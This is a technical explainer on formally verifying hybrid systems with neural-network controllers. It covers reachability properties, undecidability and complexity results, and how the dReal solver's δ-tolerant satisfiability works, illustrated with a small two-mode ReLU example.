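# Verifying discrete-time hybrid systems with neural components: dReal, Flow* and related tools

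## The systems and the safety questions asked of them

In a hybrid system, some quantities change smoothly and others jump. A car's speed and position follow the laws of motion, while its gearbox switches between gears and its software runs at fixed intervals to read the sensors and choose the next action. In a growing number of designs, a trained neural network makes that choice. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system, as described by a set of equations, never enters a dangerous state. dReal searches for a violation much as a solver searches for a solution to an equation, while Flow* computes a chain of sets that encloses all possible trajectories. Both need a precise model and a precise safety question.

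### Modes, guards and resets

The standard model is the hybrid automaton, which *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) illustrates with a thermostat. The thermostat has one real variable, the temperature x, and two modes, which are operating regimes with their own laws of motion. The temperature follows dx/dt = −0.1x when the heater is off and dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x when it is on. A guard is the condition for switching modes, and here the heater may come on once x drops below 19. An invariant is a condition that must hold for the system to remain in a mode. The "off" mode requires x ≥ 18, so the heater must come on before x falls below 18. It can come on at any temperature between 18 and 19, and a proof has to cover all of these cases.

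A reset is a change of state at the moment of switching. The thermostat has none, since a temperature does not jump. Henzinger's train has one. Its distance from a gate on a circular track is x, and when the train is 100 metres past the gate, x jumps from −100 to a value between 1,900 and 4,900 because the train is now approaching the same gate again. The new value is a range because the length of the track is uncertain.

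In discrete time each mode carries a difference equation (next state from present state) in place of a differential one. The *Survey of modeling, analysis and control of hybrid systems* covers both cases with one definition, a finite-state machine with equations of either type attached to each of its states. With a neural network N choosing the control input, the update reads

x(k+1) = f_q(x(k), N(x(k)))

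where k counts time steps, x(k) is a vector of real numbers, q is the mode in force at step k and f_q is that mode's update equation. If a switch carries a reset, the reset changes x as well. The full state is the pair of q and x.

Published models differ in what determines the mode. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), each mode applies in its own region of the state space, so x determines q. In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2018), a switching signal sets the mode, and the controller's designer may not have access to that signal. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, neural networks determine the mode. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results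 of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, describes the benchmark. Every second the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb", and the mode is the last advisory given. Each mode has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The network takes the relative altitude, the climb rate and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and scores all nine advisories. The advisory with the top score becomes the next mode. The pilot may respond to most advisories with any of several accelerations, so one state can have several successors. *A Map-Reduce Parallel Approach to Automatic Synthesis of Control Software* (2012) allows for this by defining a discrete-time linear hybrid system with a relation between present and next state instead of a function.

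A discrete-time system checks its guards only at the sampling instants, so a long step can miss a mode change. In the thermostat example, with the heater off, the temperature falls from 19 to about 17.2 in one unit of time, past the window in which the heater should have come on. *Approximate probabilistic verification of hybrid systems* (2014) therefore assumes a step short enough to contain at most one mode change.

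### The network in the loop

The physical process under control is the plant. Plant and controller together, each step's output feeding the next step's input, form the closed loop. Plants do not move in steps, of course. The steps come from the digital controller, which works by sample-and-hold: at the start of each control step it samples the state, runs the network once, and holds the output fixed until the next sample. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, write this for a control step of length δ as

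dx/dt = f(x(t), u(iδ)) for t between iδ and (i+1)δ

Between samples, the state x keeps changing while the control input u stays at the value set at the last sample. Integrating over one step gives the next sampled state as a function of the current one, and f_q denotes this function. When no exact integral is available, the usual approximation is forward Euler integration, x(k+1) = x(k) + f·δ, which changes the system under study. Real controllers also need time to compute, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) requires only that each run of the network finish within its period. immrax, one of the four tools in the 2026 competition, does not model u as constant between samples and instead treats the network as if it reacted continuously.

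The networks themselves are mostly feedforward. Such a network computes its output from the present input alone, and *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) classes it as a stateless controller, in contrast to a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step. Each layer multiplies its input y by a matrix of weights W, adds an offset b, and applies an activation function a to every entry of the result, giving a(Wy + b). The last layer usually skips the activation. Three activation functions dominate:

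- ReLU(y) = max(0, y)
- sigmoid(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1
- tanh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/(e^y + e^(−y)), the same shape rising from −1 to 1

The choice of activation function matters a good deal for verification. A ReLU network is made up of pieces, each a linear function plus a constant, but Chen and colleagues point out that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Sigmoid and tanh networks are curved, so no finite number of such pieces can reproduce them exactly.

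The neural component is usually the controller. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives "neural network control system" as the standard name for such a system. A network can also be used for perception, estimating the machine's position from a camera image. In the *Verisig* model (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), the controller receives measurements y = g(x) rather than the state x, so a perception network would form part of the path from x to u. The difficulty is specifying g. For a speedometer, g is simple arithmetic, but for a camera it includes the effects of the road, the weather and the light, and nobody has an equation for those.

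Third, a neural network can model the plant. *A Data-Driven Hybrid Automaton Framework to Modeling Complex Dynamical Systems* (2023) fits one network per mode to recorded data and uses it as that mode's update equation. This is convenient when the physics is unknown, but Ivanov and colleagues had already objected in 2018 that it is unclear how properties of the approximating network relate to properties of the actual plant.

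Open-loop verification studies the network on its own. As *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines it, it tries to show that for every input in a given set, the output stays out of a forbidden set. This field is much more mature, but it covers only the network's outputs, and whether a steering command of 0.5 is safe depends on what the car is doing.

### A system small enough to check by hand

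The following example recurs with each method. The state is one number x, starting anywhere in [−1, 1]. The network has a single hidden layer of two ReLU neurons:

N(x) = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

The plant has two modes, with the guard at 0.6. Writing x' for the next state:

x' = x + N(x) when x ≤ 0.6

x' = x + 0.4 N(x) when x > 0.6

One can picture an actuator that loses 60% of its strength above 0.6. A state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1.2.

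For positive x, the second ReLU is zero and the first equals x, so N(x) = −0.5x. For negative x, the first is zero and the second equals −x, so N(x) is again −0.5x. The network therefore multiplies its input by −0.5. In the lower mode x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and in the upper mode x' = x − 0.2x = 0.8x, so every step shrinks |x| by at least a fifth. Since |x| starts at 1 or less, it never reaches 1.2, and the system is always safe.

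The input to a verification tool contains two ReLUs, two update equations, a guard, the starting interval and the unsafe set, but none of this argument.

### Kinds of property

The most common question is whether a system stays safe over a finite horizon. Xiang and colleagues define the reachable set at step k, X_k, as all states the closed loop can be in after k steps from some allowed starting state. The system is safe over a horizon of T steps when none of X_0, X_1, …, X_T contains an unsafe state. In the example, X_0 is [−1, 1] and X_1 is [−0.5, 0.3] ∪ (0.48, 0.8]. The gap in X_1 arises because the update jumps from 0.3 to 0.48 as x crosses the guard. A typical benchmark of this type in the 2026 competition is adaptive cruise control, in which the car in front brakes suddenly and the car behind, controlled by a neural network, has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds, or 50 control steps.

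Reaching a goal is a separate requirement. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines this to mean that for every starting state there is some step t within the horizon at which all states reachable from it lie in the goal set. The step t may differ between starting states, but for each one it must be the same for every disturbance the model allows. The example satisfies this property for the goal |x| ≤ 0.1 and a horizon of six steps. The slowest start is x = 1, which passes through 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.256 and 0.128 and reaches 0.064 at step six.

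A reach-avoid specification combines the two, requiring the system to reach the goal and avoid unsafe states. In *Closing the Loop*, the system must avoid them for the entire horizon. Temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can also express a weaker version, in which the system must avoid unsafe states only until it reaches the goal. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys this notation. A robot that reaches its charging station and then falls down the stairs satisfies only the weaker version. Some benchmarks also require the system to settle and stay settled. The competition's cart-pole controller has to hold cart position, pole angle and angular velocity within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10.

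None of this proves that the system is safe after second 10. Proving safety for unlimited time requires an invariant set. Chen and colleagues call a set positively invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it at all later steps. If such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is always safe. In the example, [−1, 1] is such a set, because both 0.5x and 0.8x map it into itself.

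Stability concerns an equilibrium, a state at which the system stays once it is there. The equilibrium at 0 is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to it. The example satisfies |x(k)| ≤ 0.8^k |x(0)|, so it is geometrically stable, which is stronger than asymptotically stable. Stability does not imply safety, since a stable aircraft can overshoot and hit a mountain before it settles, nor does safety imply stability, since a satellite can orbit safely forever without converging to an equilibrium.

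All of these are worst-case statements, which hold for every disturbance in an allowed set. If the disturbance has a known probability distribution, one can instead try to prove a lower bound on the probability that the system behaves as required. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) gives a two-variable example with a random disturbance, uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, at every step. The state starts with x between 0.2 and 0.3 and y between −0.1 and 0.1, and it has to reach the square [−0.2, 0.2]² without leaving [−1, 1]². The property to verify is that it does so with probability at least p, and the paper's experiments include thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. A proof at 0.6 still allows the system to fail with probability up to 0.4, and it depends on the assumed distribution.

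### Why tests prove none of them

Industry relies mostly on testing. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how well sampling scales, but note that it cannot provide formal guarantees. The worst-case properties above apply to every starting state in some set. An interval contains infinitely many states, so a finite number of runs leaves nearly all of them untested.

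Simulation from a grid of starting points can miss a narrow spike in a network's output. Suppose we add three ReLU neurons to the example's network that together produce a spike of height 2, centred on x = 0.3005 and zero outside the stretch from 0.3001 to 0.3009. We then simulate from 2,001 starting points, spaced 0.001 apart from −1 to 1. None of them falls inside the spike. No later state does either, because outside the spike the lower mode never produces a value above 0.3, and any positive value from the upper mode is above 0.48. Every simulated run decays towards zero, however long it continues, but a run starting at x = 0.3005 reaches 2.15 in one step.

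A million random starts would almost certainly expose this particular fault. But the competition's quadrotor starts with six uncertain variables, and a spike equally narrow in each of them would fill about 4 parts in 10^21 of the starting box. Simulation also leaves a gap for properties over unlimited time, because every run stops. It works somewhat better for probabilistic properties, since random runs can estimate the probability with a stated confidence, but an unlucky batch can still mislead, so this is not proof either.

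Samples can support a proof when something else is known about the states between them. Zhang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how far the outcome can move when the starting state moves by a given amount. They prove that the combined system has such a constant whenever the plant and the network both have one. Their tool samples the system and uses the constant to bound the outcomes between samples. The tool has to estimate the constant, so the result depends on how good that estimate is. If the outcome jumps, as it does at 0.6 in the example, no such constant exists for the whole starting interval.

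A test can refute, though. One genuine trajectory into the unsafe set settles the matter.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Tools can rarely compute the exact reachable set, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain some, the reachable set may or may not. In the lower mode of the example, suppose a tool uses only the facts that x lies in [−1, 0.6] and N(x) lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the two ranges puts x' in [−1.5, 1.1], which includes unsafe states below −1.2. But x' = −1.5 requires both x = −1 and N(x) = −0.5, and the network's output at x = −1 is +0.5. The tool raises a false alarm because its calculation leaves out how the network's output depends on the state.

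Over-approximation can also prove that a system reaches its goal, because if the enlarged set lies wholly inside the goal, so does the true set. But backward analysis from the goal computes the set of states certain to reach it, and enlarging that set would include states that miss the goal. Akinwande and colleagues therefore under-approximate this set in FaBRIC, their algorithm for combined forward and backward analysis.

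A tool is sound if it answers "safe" only when its model of the system is safe. It is complete if it also settles every case, proving each property that holds and refuting each that does not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. No algorithm can be both sound and complete for hybrid systems in general, so practical tools give up completeness and return one of three answers. "Verified" means that an over-approximation of the system met the specification. "Falsified" means that the tool found a trajectory that violates it. "Unknown" means that the tool established neither, so the system may be safe or unsafe.

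In the competition results that Sasaki and colleagues list for CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, the tool verified 14 of 23 problem instances, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown. For most benchmarks, CORA begins with random simulations. When one of them breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous set-based bounds before it reports a violation, because rounding and integration errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a violation that the equations do not. One of the two unknowns is a spacecraft docking problem, whose simulated runs look stable but whose computed reachable set grows too large to be useful. The cart-pole result, one of the 14 verified, covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies, with each dimension cut to 40% of its original width.

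## Which of these questions a computer can decide

A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Some of the questions in the previous section are undecidable, so no tool can settle every instance of them. A better tool might still settle the two instances that CORA left unknown.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, studied the most basic of these questions, which is whether a plant controlled by a ReLU network can ever get from any state in a given starting set to a state in a given target set. If the target states are the unsafe ones, this is the safety question with no time limit. Mathematicians already knew that a sufficiently complicated plant makes the question undecidable even without a controller. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that it remains undecidable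 when the plant only copies the network's output into the state, so that x(k+1) = N(x(k)).

### A computer made of ReLUs

Their proof turns a very simple computer, the two-counter machine, into a network. The machine has a program of numbered lines and two counters, each holding a whole number that is zero or more and can grow without limit. It knows four instructions:

- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and goes on to the next line.
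- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless the counter is already 0, and goes on to the next line.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0, and otherwise goes on to the next line.
- STOP, always the last line, ends the run.

Both counters start at 0 and the run starts at line 0. One program has INC(0) on line 0, DEC(0) on line 1, JZ(0, 0) on line 2 and STOP on line 3. Counter 0 rises to 1 and falls back to 0, line 2 jumps back to line 0, and the machine runs forever. With DEC(1) on line 1 instead, counter 0 would still hold 1 at line 2, and the machine would stop. A program this short can be checked by hand, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops. Schilling and Zimmermann take this result from Marvin Minsky's 1967 book on computation.

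The network's state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the counters c0 and c1. For each line ℓ, a small group of neurons (a gadget) detects whether the machine is on that line. One formula that does this is

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

which equals 1 when p = ℓ and 0 when p is any other whole number. A second gadget then uses a as a switch. For INC(0) it adds a to both p and c0. For DEC(0) it adds a to p and replaces c0 with ReLU(c0 − a), which cannot fall below 0. For JZ(0, m) it computes z = ReLU(a − c0), which is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and the counter is 0, and then replaces p with p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z. If z = 1, the new p is m. If a = 0, none of these gadgets changes anything.

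The network runs all the instruction gadgets in parallel in one pass. A program of K lines needs K − 1 gadgets, since STOP needs none, and at most one is active. While the program is running, the other K − 2 return the old values, so the output layer adds up all the results and subtracts K − 2 copies of the old values to get the machine's next configuration.

The plant copies the three numbers into the state, and the next control step executes the next instruction. The starting state is (0, 0, 0), and the target is every state with p = K − 1, the STOP line. The closed loop reaches the target exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide which programs stop. The undecidability comes from repeating the pass without limit while the state carries the counters from each pass to the next. A single pass does not cause it, since it executes only one instruction.

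The network is an ordinary one with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, which get wider as the program gets longer. There is one starting state and no disturbance, so there is only one trajectory. A computer can follow it exactly but cannot always determine when continuing is pointless.

One hidden layer also suffices if it is wide enough. Schilling and Zimmermann place the six hidden layers side by side in a single layer. Each control step then advances the data by one original layer, so seven steps reproduce one original step. A single 1 cycles through seven extra state variables to mark every seventh step, and reaching the target counts only at those steps. With this construction, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the program.

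Reachability for unlimited time is undecidable even when the state is bounded, like a car's speed, and cannot grow forever as the counters can. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) showed this in *Iterated Narrow Networks* for networks that have at most four neurons in each hidden layer and keep the state inside the box [0, 1]⁴. They store the machine's memory as the digits of a number in base 4, using only the digits 1 and 3. This leaves gaps between numbers that begin with different digits, so a continuous function such as a ReLU network can read the first digit.

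### Decidable questions, and how hard they are

Without the loop, the question is decidable. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) consider whether some input in a given set produces an output in another given set after a single pass through the network. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, which means that every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with such certificates. The certificate is a list that records whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. For a fixed list, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and linear programming quickly finds a suitable input that matches it or shows that there is none. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ lists to try.

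Katz and colleagues had published the NP-completeness result in 2017, but both halves of their proof were flawed. To show that the problem is in NP, they used the input itself as the certificate, but they did not show that a real-valued input can be written with finitely many digits. To show that it is NP-hard, they encoded 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas. The encoding needs every network input to be exactly 0 or 1, but the gadget meant to enforce this also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also showed that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound.

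A problem can be NP-complete without needing exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time, was never proved, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. The disproof is an algorithm for 3-SAT with a proof that it takes less than exponential time. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the proof-checking system Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound, which still refutes the hypothesis. The bound is not polynomial, so whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time remains open.

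With a fixed horizon, the loop becomes a finite problem again, provided the plant is linear in each mode, because T control steps amount to T copies of the network and the plant in a row, with finitely many linear pieces overall. In the example from the previous section, two ReLUs and one guard allow 2³ = 8 combinations per step and 8⁶ = 262,144 over six steps. Only five of these occur, leaving aside the start x = 0. Negative states stay negative, states between 0 and 0.6 stay there, and states above 0.6 spend one, two or three steps in the upper mode before leaving it. The worst case is hard, however, since Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) proved in *On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* that the fixed-horizon problem is NP-complete for two or more state variables.

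That result is stated in terms of the number of steps. The effort grows faster relative to the length of the problem statement, because a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down. Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is NEXP-complete by this measure, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

Curved activation functions make decidability uncertain even for a single pass through a network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact verification of networks that may use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation as well as ReLU is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists. A positive answer was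 still only a conjecture in September 2026, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026).

No algorithm can decide exactly whether an arbitrary formula with sine is satisfiable over the real numbers, as Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) recall in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. Sine appears in the equations of almost anything that turns, including cars and pendulums. It crosses zero at regular intervals forever, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers, and whether equations over the whole numbers have solutions is undecidable. This argument needs variables with unlimited range, so it does not apply to an angle confined to one turn.

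### An algorithm that can only find violations

Whether a system can reach a target is undecidable, but for a large class of plants it is semi-decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that always halts with "yes" if the system can reach the target, but may run forever if it cannot.

Simulation is enough for a single starting state, but a set of starting states usually contains infinitely many, so the procedure has to treat them all at once. It writes each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and uses Büchi automata, finite-state machines that read infinite strings and accept one if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. These automata can check addition, multiplication by a constant and linear inequalities, and Sälzer and colleagues had already shown that they can also represent ReLU networks. If an automaton can represent the plant too, the procedure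 builds a single automaton for the starting states, k control steps and the target, and tests whether it accepts any string. It does this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn.

Plants with a linear update in each mode qualify, as long as the guards are linear inequalities and exactly one guard holds at a time. The dynamics of some adaptive cruise controls fit this description, as does the two-mode example. But when the target in that example is |x| > 1.2, the procedure checks one step after another without reaching the target and never terminates, even though two lines of algebra prove the system safe.

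A second procedure could search for safety proofs in parallel. This would work for many systems, but whatever form of computer-checkable certificate a tool uses, some safe systems have none. If every safe system had one, running the two searches side by side would decide whether any given system is safe, which is impossible.

### Contrived networks and trained ones

These theorems may not matter for the networks used in practice, because nobody trains a network to be a two-counter machine.

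The constructions are fragile. If the four-line program starts at p = 0.1 instead of 0, the gadgets above run line 0 at 90% strength and line 1 at 10%, and the result no longer corresponds to any program. In the construction by Bournez and colleagues, each shift of the memory multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of 10⁻¹² grows to the size of the whole box in about 20 shifts. A controller trained to stabilise a system should shrink errors instead. In the two-mode example, |x| shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, so every trajectory is within 0.05 of zero after 14 steps. Whether the system ever reaches a target farther from zero than that therefore depends only on its first 14 steps. Bournez and colleagues believe that ruling out expansion makes reachability easier in general, but they have not proved it. They also acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not explain how solvers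 behave on trained networks.

Bazille and colleagues consider a system whose state stays in a box and which rounds that state to a fixed grid after every step, much as a digital computer does. Such a system has finitely many states, so reachability for unlimited time is also decidable. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and the grid for a realistic system has an enormous number of points.

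Difficulties arise even for a system with no network and no modes that applies the same linear map at every step. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) explains that deciding whether such a system ever lands exactly on a given hyperplane, a flat set one dimension smaller than the space, is the Skolem Problem. Mathematicians have worked on this problem for nearly a century, and *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) lists it as open from order 5, which corresponds to five state variables. An engineer may not need to know whether a system hits an infinitely thin target exactly, but a tool that promises exact answers must be able to decide this.

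The undecidability theorem means that any tool that accepts arbitrary ReLU controllers and unlimited time horizons must fail on some controllers, including some with ordinary-looking architectures. It gives no reason to expect failure on a particular trained controller. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to how hard that controller will be to verify. A neuron is unstable if its ReLU's input can be positive or negative within the set of states under study. The other ReLUs act as linear functions on that set, so they don't add to the 2ⁿ cases.

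### What tools give up

Most tools avoid undecidability by bounding the time horizon. A proof for the 50 steps of the cruise-control benchmark therefore does not cover step 51. Some tools search instead for a certificate that covers unlimited time, such as a barrier function, but the search may fail.

Another way to make these questions decidable is to tolerate a small numerical error. dReal returns either that the formula is unsatisfiable or that it becomes satisfiable when its constraints are relaxed by a chosen δ. When both are true, either answer counts as correct. Gao and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always give a correct answer of this kind for variables with bounded ranges, even with sine and exponentials in the formula. With those functions the problem is NP-complete, and Bournez and colleagues found the same for a single pass through sigmoid and tanh networks only six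 neurons wide.

Tools can also compute an over-approximation and return "unknown" when it doesn't settle the question. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) starts from exact reachable sets, whose descriptions grow with every unstable ReLU at every step. To limit this growth, the method replaces the graphs of some of these ReLUs with triangles that contain them. The triangles can cause false alarms, in which case the tool has to restore some of the exact graphs or return "unknown".

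## dReal: satisfiability up to a numerical tolerance

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. For dReal, the theory is arithmetic on real numbers. Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke presented dReal in 2013. It accepts formulas with sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations. No solver can give exact answers for all such formulas, so dReal works up to a tolerance δ. To check safety, one writes a formula that has a solution exactly when the system can become unsafe, and uses dReal to search for one.

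### From a safety question to a formula

The formula contains a separate copy of the state for every time step. Let Init(x) mean that x is an allowed starting state, Trans(x, x') that the system can move from x to x' in one step, and U the set of unsafe states. Gao and colleagues then write the question "can the system be unsafe after n steps?" as

there exist x_0, …, x_n such that Init(x_0) and Trans(x_0, x_1) and … and Trans(x_(n−1), x_n) and x_n ∈ U

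This technique is called bounded model checking. A solution is a complete trajectory from a starting state to an unsafe one. To cover every step up to a horizon T, one can check a formula for each n = 0, 1, …, T in turn, or check a single formula that ends with "x_0 ∈ U or x_1 ∈ U or … or x_T ∈ U".

The network and the modes go into Trans. For the two-mode example, the first step reads

- h1 = max(0, x0) and h2 = max(0, −x0)
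- u0 = −0.5 h1 + 0.5 h2
- (x0 ≤ 0.6 and x1 = x0 + u0) or (x0 > 0.6 and x1 = x0 + 0.4 u0)

Each neuron has its own variable and equation, and the modes form a disjunction. With −1 ≤ x0 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ 1.2 added, the formula is satisfiable exactly when the system can reach the upper safety limit after one step. A second step repeats the three lines with fresh variables h3, h4, u1 and x2. If the plant is a differential equation, its solution replaces the sums in the last line.

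### What the tolerance changes

Gao and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that every constraint has the form f(x) = 0. An inequality such as x1 ≥ 1.2 becomes x1 − 1.2 − v = 0, where v is a new variable that cannot be negative. The δ-weakening of the formula replaces each f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ, which turns x1 ≥ 1.2 into x1 ≥ 1.2 − δ. The solver returns one of two answers:

- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
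- δ-sat: the δ-weakening has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, so the solver may return either answer only when the weakened formula has a solution and the original does not.

In the example, x1 reaches its maximum of 0.8 when x0 = 1. With dReal's default δ of 0.001, the weakened formula allows h1 to be 0.999 instead of 1 and h2 to be 0.001 instead of 0, and the equations for u0 and x1 can each be off by another 0.001. x1 can then rise to 0.8018. The final inequality also has a slack of 0.001, so the weakened version of "x1 ≥ c" has a solution for every c up to 0.8028.

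For the query "x1 ≥ 1.2", dReal must return unsat, because 1.2 is far above this limit. The query "x1 ≥ 0.8005" has no solution either, but its weakening does, so dReal may return δ-sat. If δ is reduced to 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.80028 and only unsat is correct. For "x1 > 0.8", which is also false, δ-sat is permitted however small δ is, because any weakening gives the query a solution.

An unsat answer is therefore exact and proves that no trajectory allowed by the equations enters the unsafe set at the steps the formula covers. This is a "verified" result in the sense of the first section. A δ-sat answer may be a false alarm, so on its own it amounts to "unknown". dReal also returns a small box of values with each δ-sat answer. For sin(x) + cos(y) = z with all three variables between 0 and 10, the example in dReal's code repository returns intervals around x = 1.247, y = 8.929 and z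 = 0.068, each less than 0.001 wide. For a safety query, a rigorous simulation started from the box can check whether the trajectory becomes unsafe. For the query "x1 ≥ 0.8005", x1 would reach at most 0.8 in that simulation, which would show that the δ-sat answer was a false alarm.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts a property only when dReal returns unsat, and counts δ-sat as inconclusive. *SOVER* (2026), which checks whether two versions of an optimisation problem are equivalent, looks only for violations larger than a margin that exceeds δ, so the weakening alone cannot produce one. The margin needed depends on how the formula is written. In the example above it is 2.8δ, because five constraints each contribute some slack. Substituting the neurons' equations into the last line leaves a single inequality per mode, so a margin just above δ is enough.

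Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat as useful in its own right, arguing that a system can hardly be called safe in practice if a shift of δ in its equations makes it unsafe, since no physical plant matches its equations to three decimal places. This argument is good when δ acts on a quantity such as a measured speed, but weaker when it acts on a neuron inside a digital controller, whose output does not drift by 0.001. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) also points out that δ perturbs the description of a system, not its trajectories. If a plant doubles every deviation at each step, an error of 0.001 in the first step grows to about 0.5 by the tenth. The effect of δ also depends on how the equations are scaled, because multiplying an equation by 1,000 makes the same δ a thousand times stricter without changing the solutions. A result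 of "δ-sat at 0.001" therefore does not by itself show how far the real system is from danger.

### Why the tolerance makes the problem decidable

The proof by Gao and colleagues assumes that every variable has a bounded range and that every function in the formula is computable to any desired accuracy. Such functions are continuous, and on a bounded box one can calculate how fine a grid must be so that every point has a nearby grid point where each function's value differs by less than δ/4. The procedure computes each function at every grid point to within δ/8 and tests the formula with "|f| < δ/2" in place of "f = 0".

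If a grid point passes, the true values there are below 5δ/8, so the weakened formula has a solution and the answer is δ-sat. A point on the edge of an open range must be moved slightly inwards, and the remaining 3δ/8 leaves room for this. If no grid point passes, some condition of the formula is violated by at least 3δ/8 at each one. Moving from a grid point to any nearby point changes the functions by less than δ/4, so the condition is still violated by at least δ/8. The formula therefore fails everywhere, and the answer is unsat. This method needs a positive δ because no grid would be fine enough for δ = 0.

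A single grid point is a short certificate for δ-sat, so the problem is in NP for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. For formulas with solutions of differential equations whose right-hand sides are Lipschitz continuous, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, because computing one such solution can be that hard.

The grid has too many points to check in practice. One step of the example has five variables, and at δ = 0.001 the grid has about 2.5 × 10²⁰ points even if each variable ranges over an interval of length 2. dReal therefore needs a search that discards large regions at once.

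### How the search works

dReal combines a SAT solver, which handles only true and false, with interval constraint propagation, which handles the numbers.

1. The SAT solver treats each constraint as a letter that can be true or false and picks a set of constraints that satisfies all the "and"s and "or"s. In the example, this means picking a mode.
2. Interval constraint propagation starts from a box, one interval per variable, and uses each constraint to cut away values that cannot satisfy it. This is pruning.
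3. If the box becomes empty, the solver discards it. If pruning no longer shrinks the box and some interval is still wider than a threshold, the solver bisects that interval and returns to step 2 with each half.
4. If a box survives pruning and all its intervals are below the threshold, the solver returns δ-sat. If every box turns out empty, the SAT solver picks a different set of constraints. Once it has none left, the answer is unsat.

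Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with x − y² = 0, where x lies in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. For y between 2 and 4, y² is at least 4, but x is at most 2, so one cut reduces y to [0, 2]. Further cuts narrow it to about [1, 1.42]. If y could also be negative, pruning would stop at [−1.42, 1.42], because a single interval cannot leave out the gap between −1 and 1. Bisecting at 0 gives two halves that prune to [−1.42, −1] and [1, 1.42].

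They also proved that a pruning rule is sufficient if it never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and leaves a box only when interval arithmetic cannot exclude a solution in it. Because pruning never removes a solution, an unsat answer is exact. The solver can then choose a threshold small enough that no function varies by δ or more within a final box, which makes a δ-sat answer correct.

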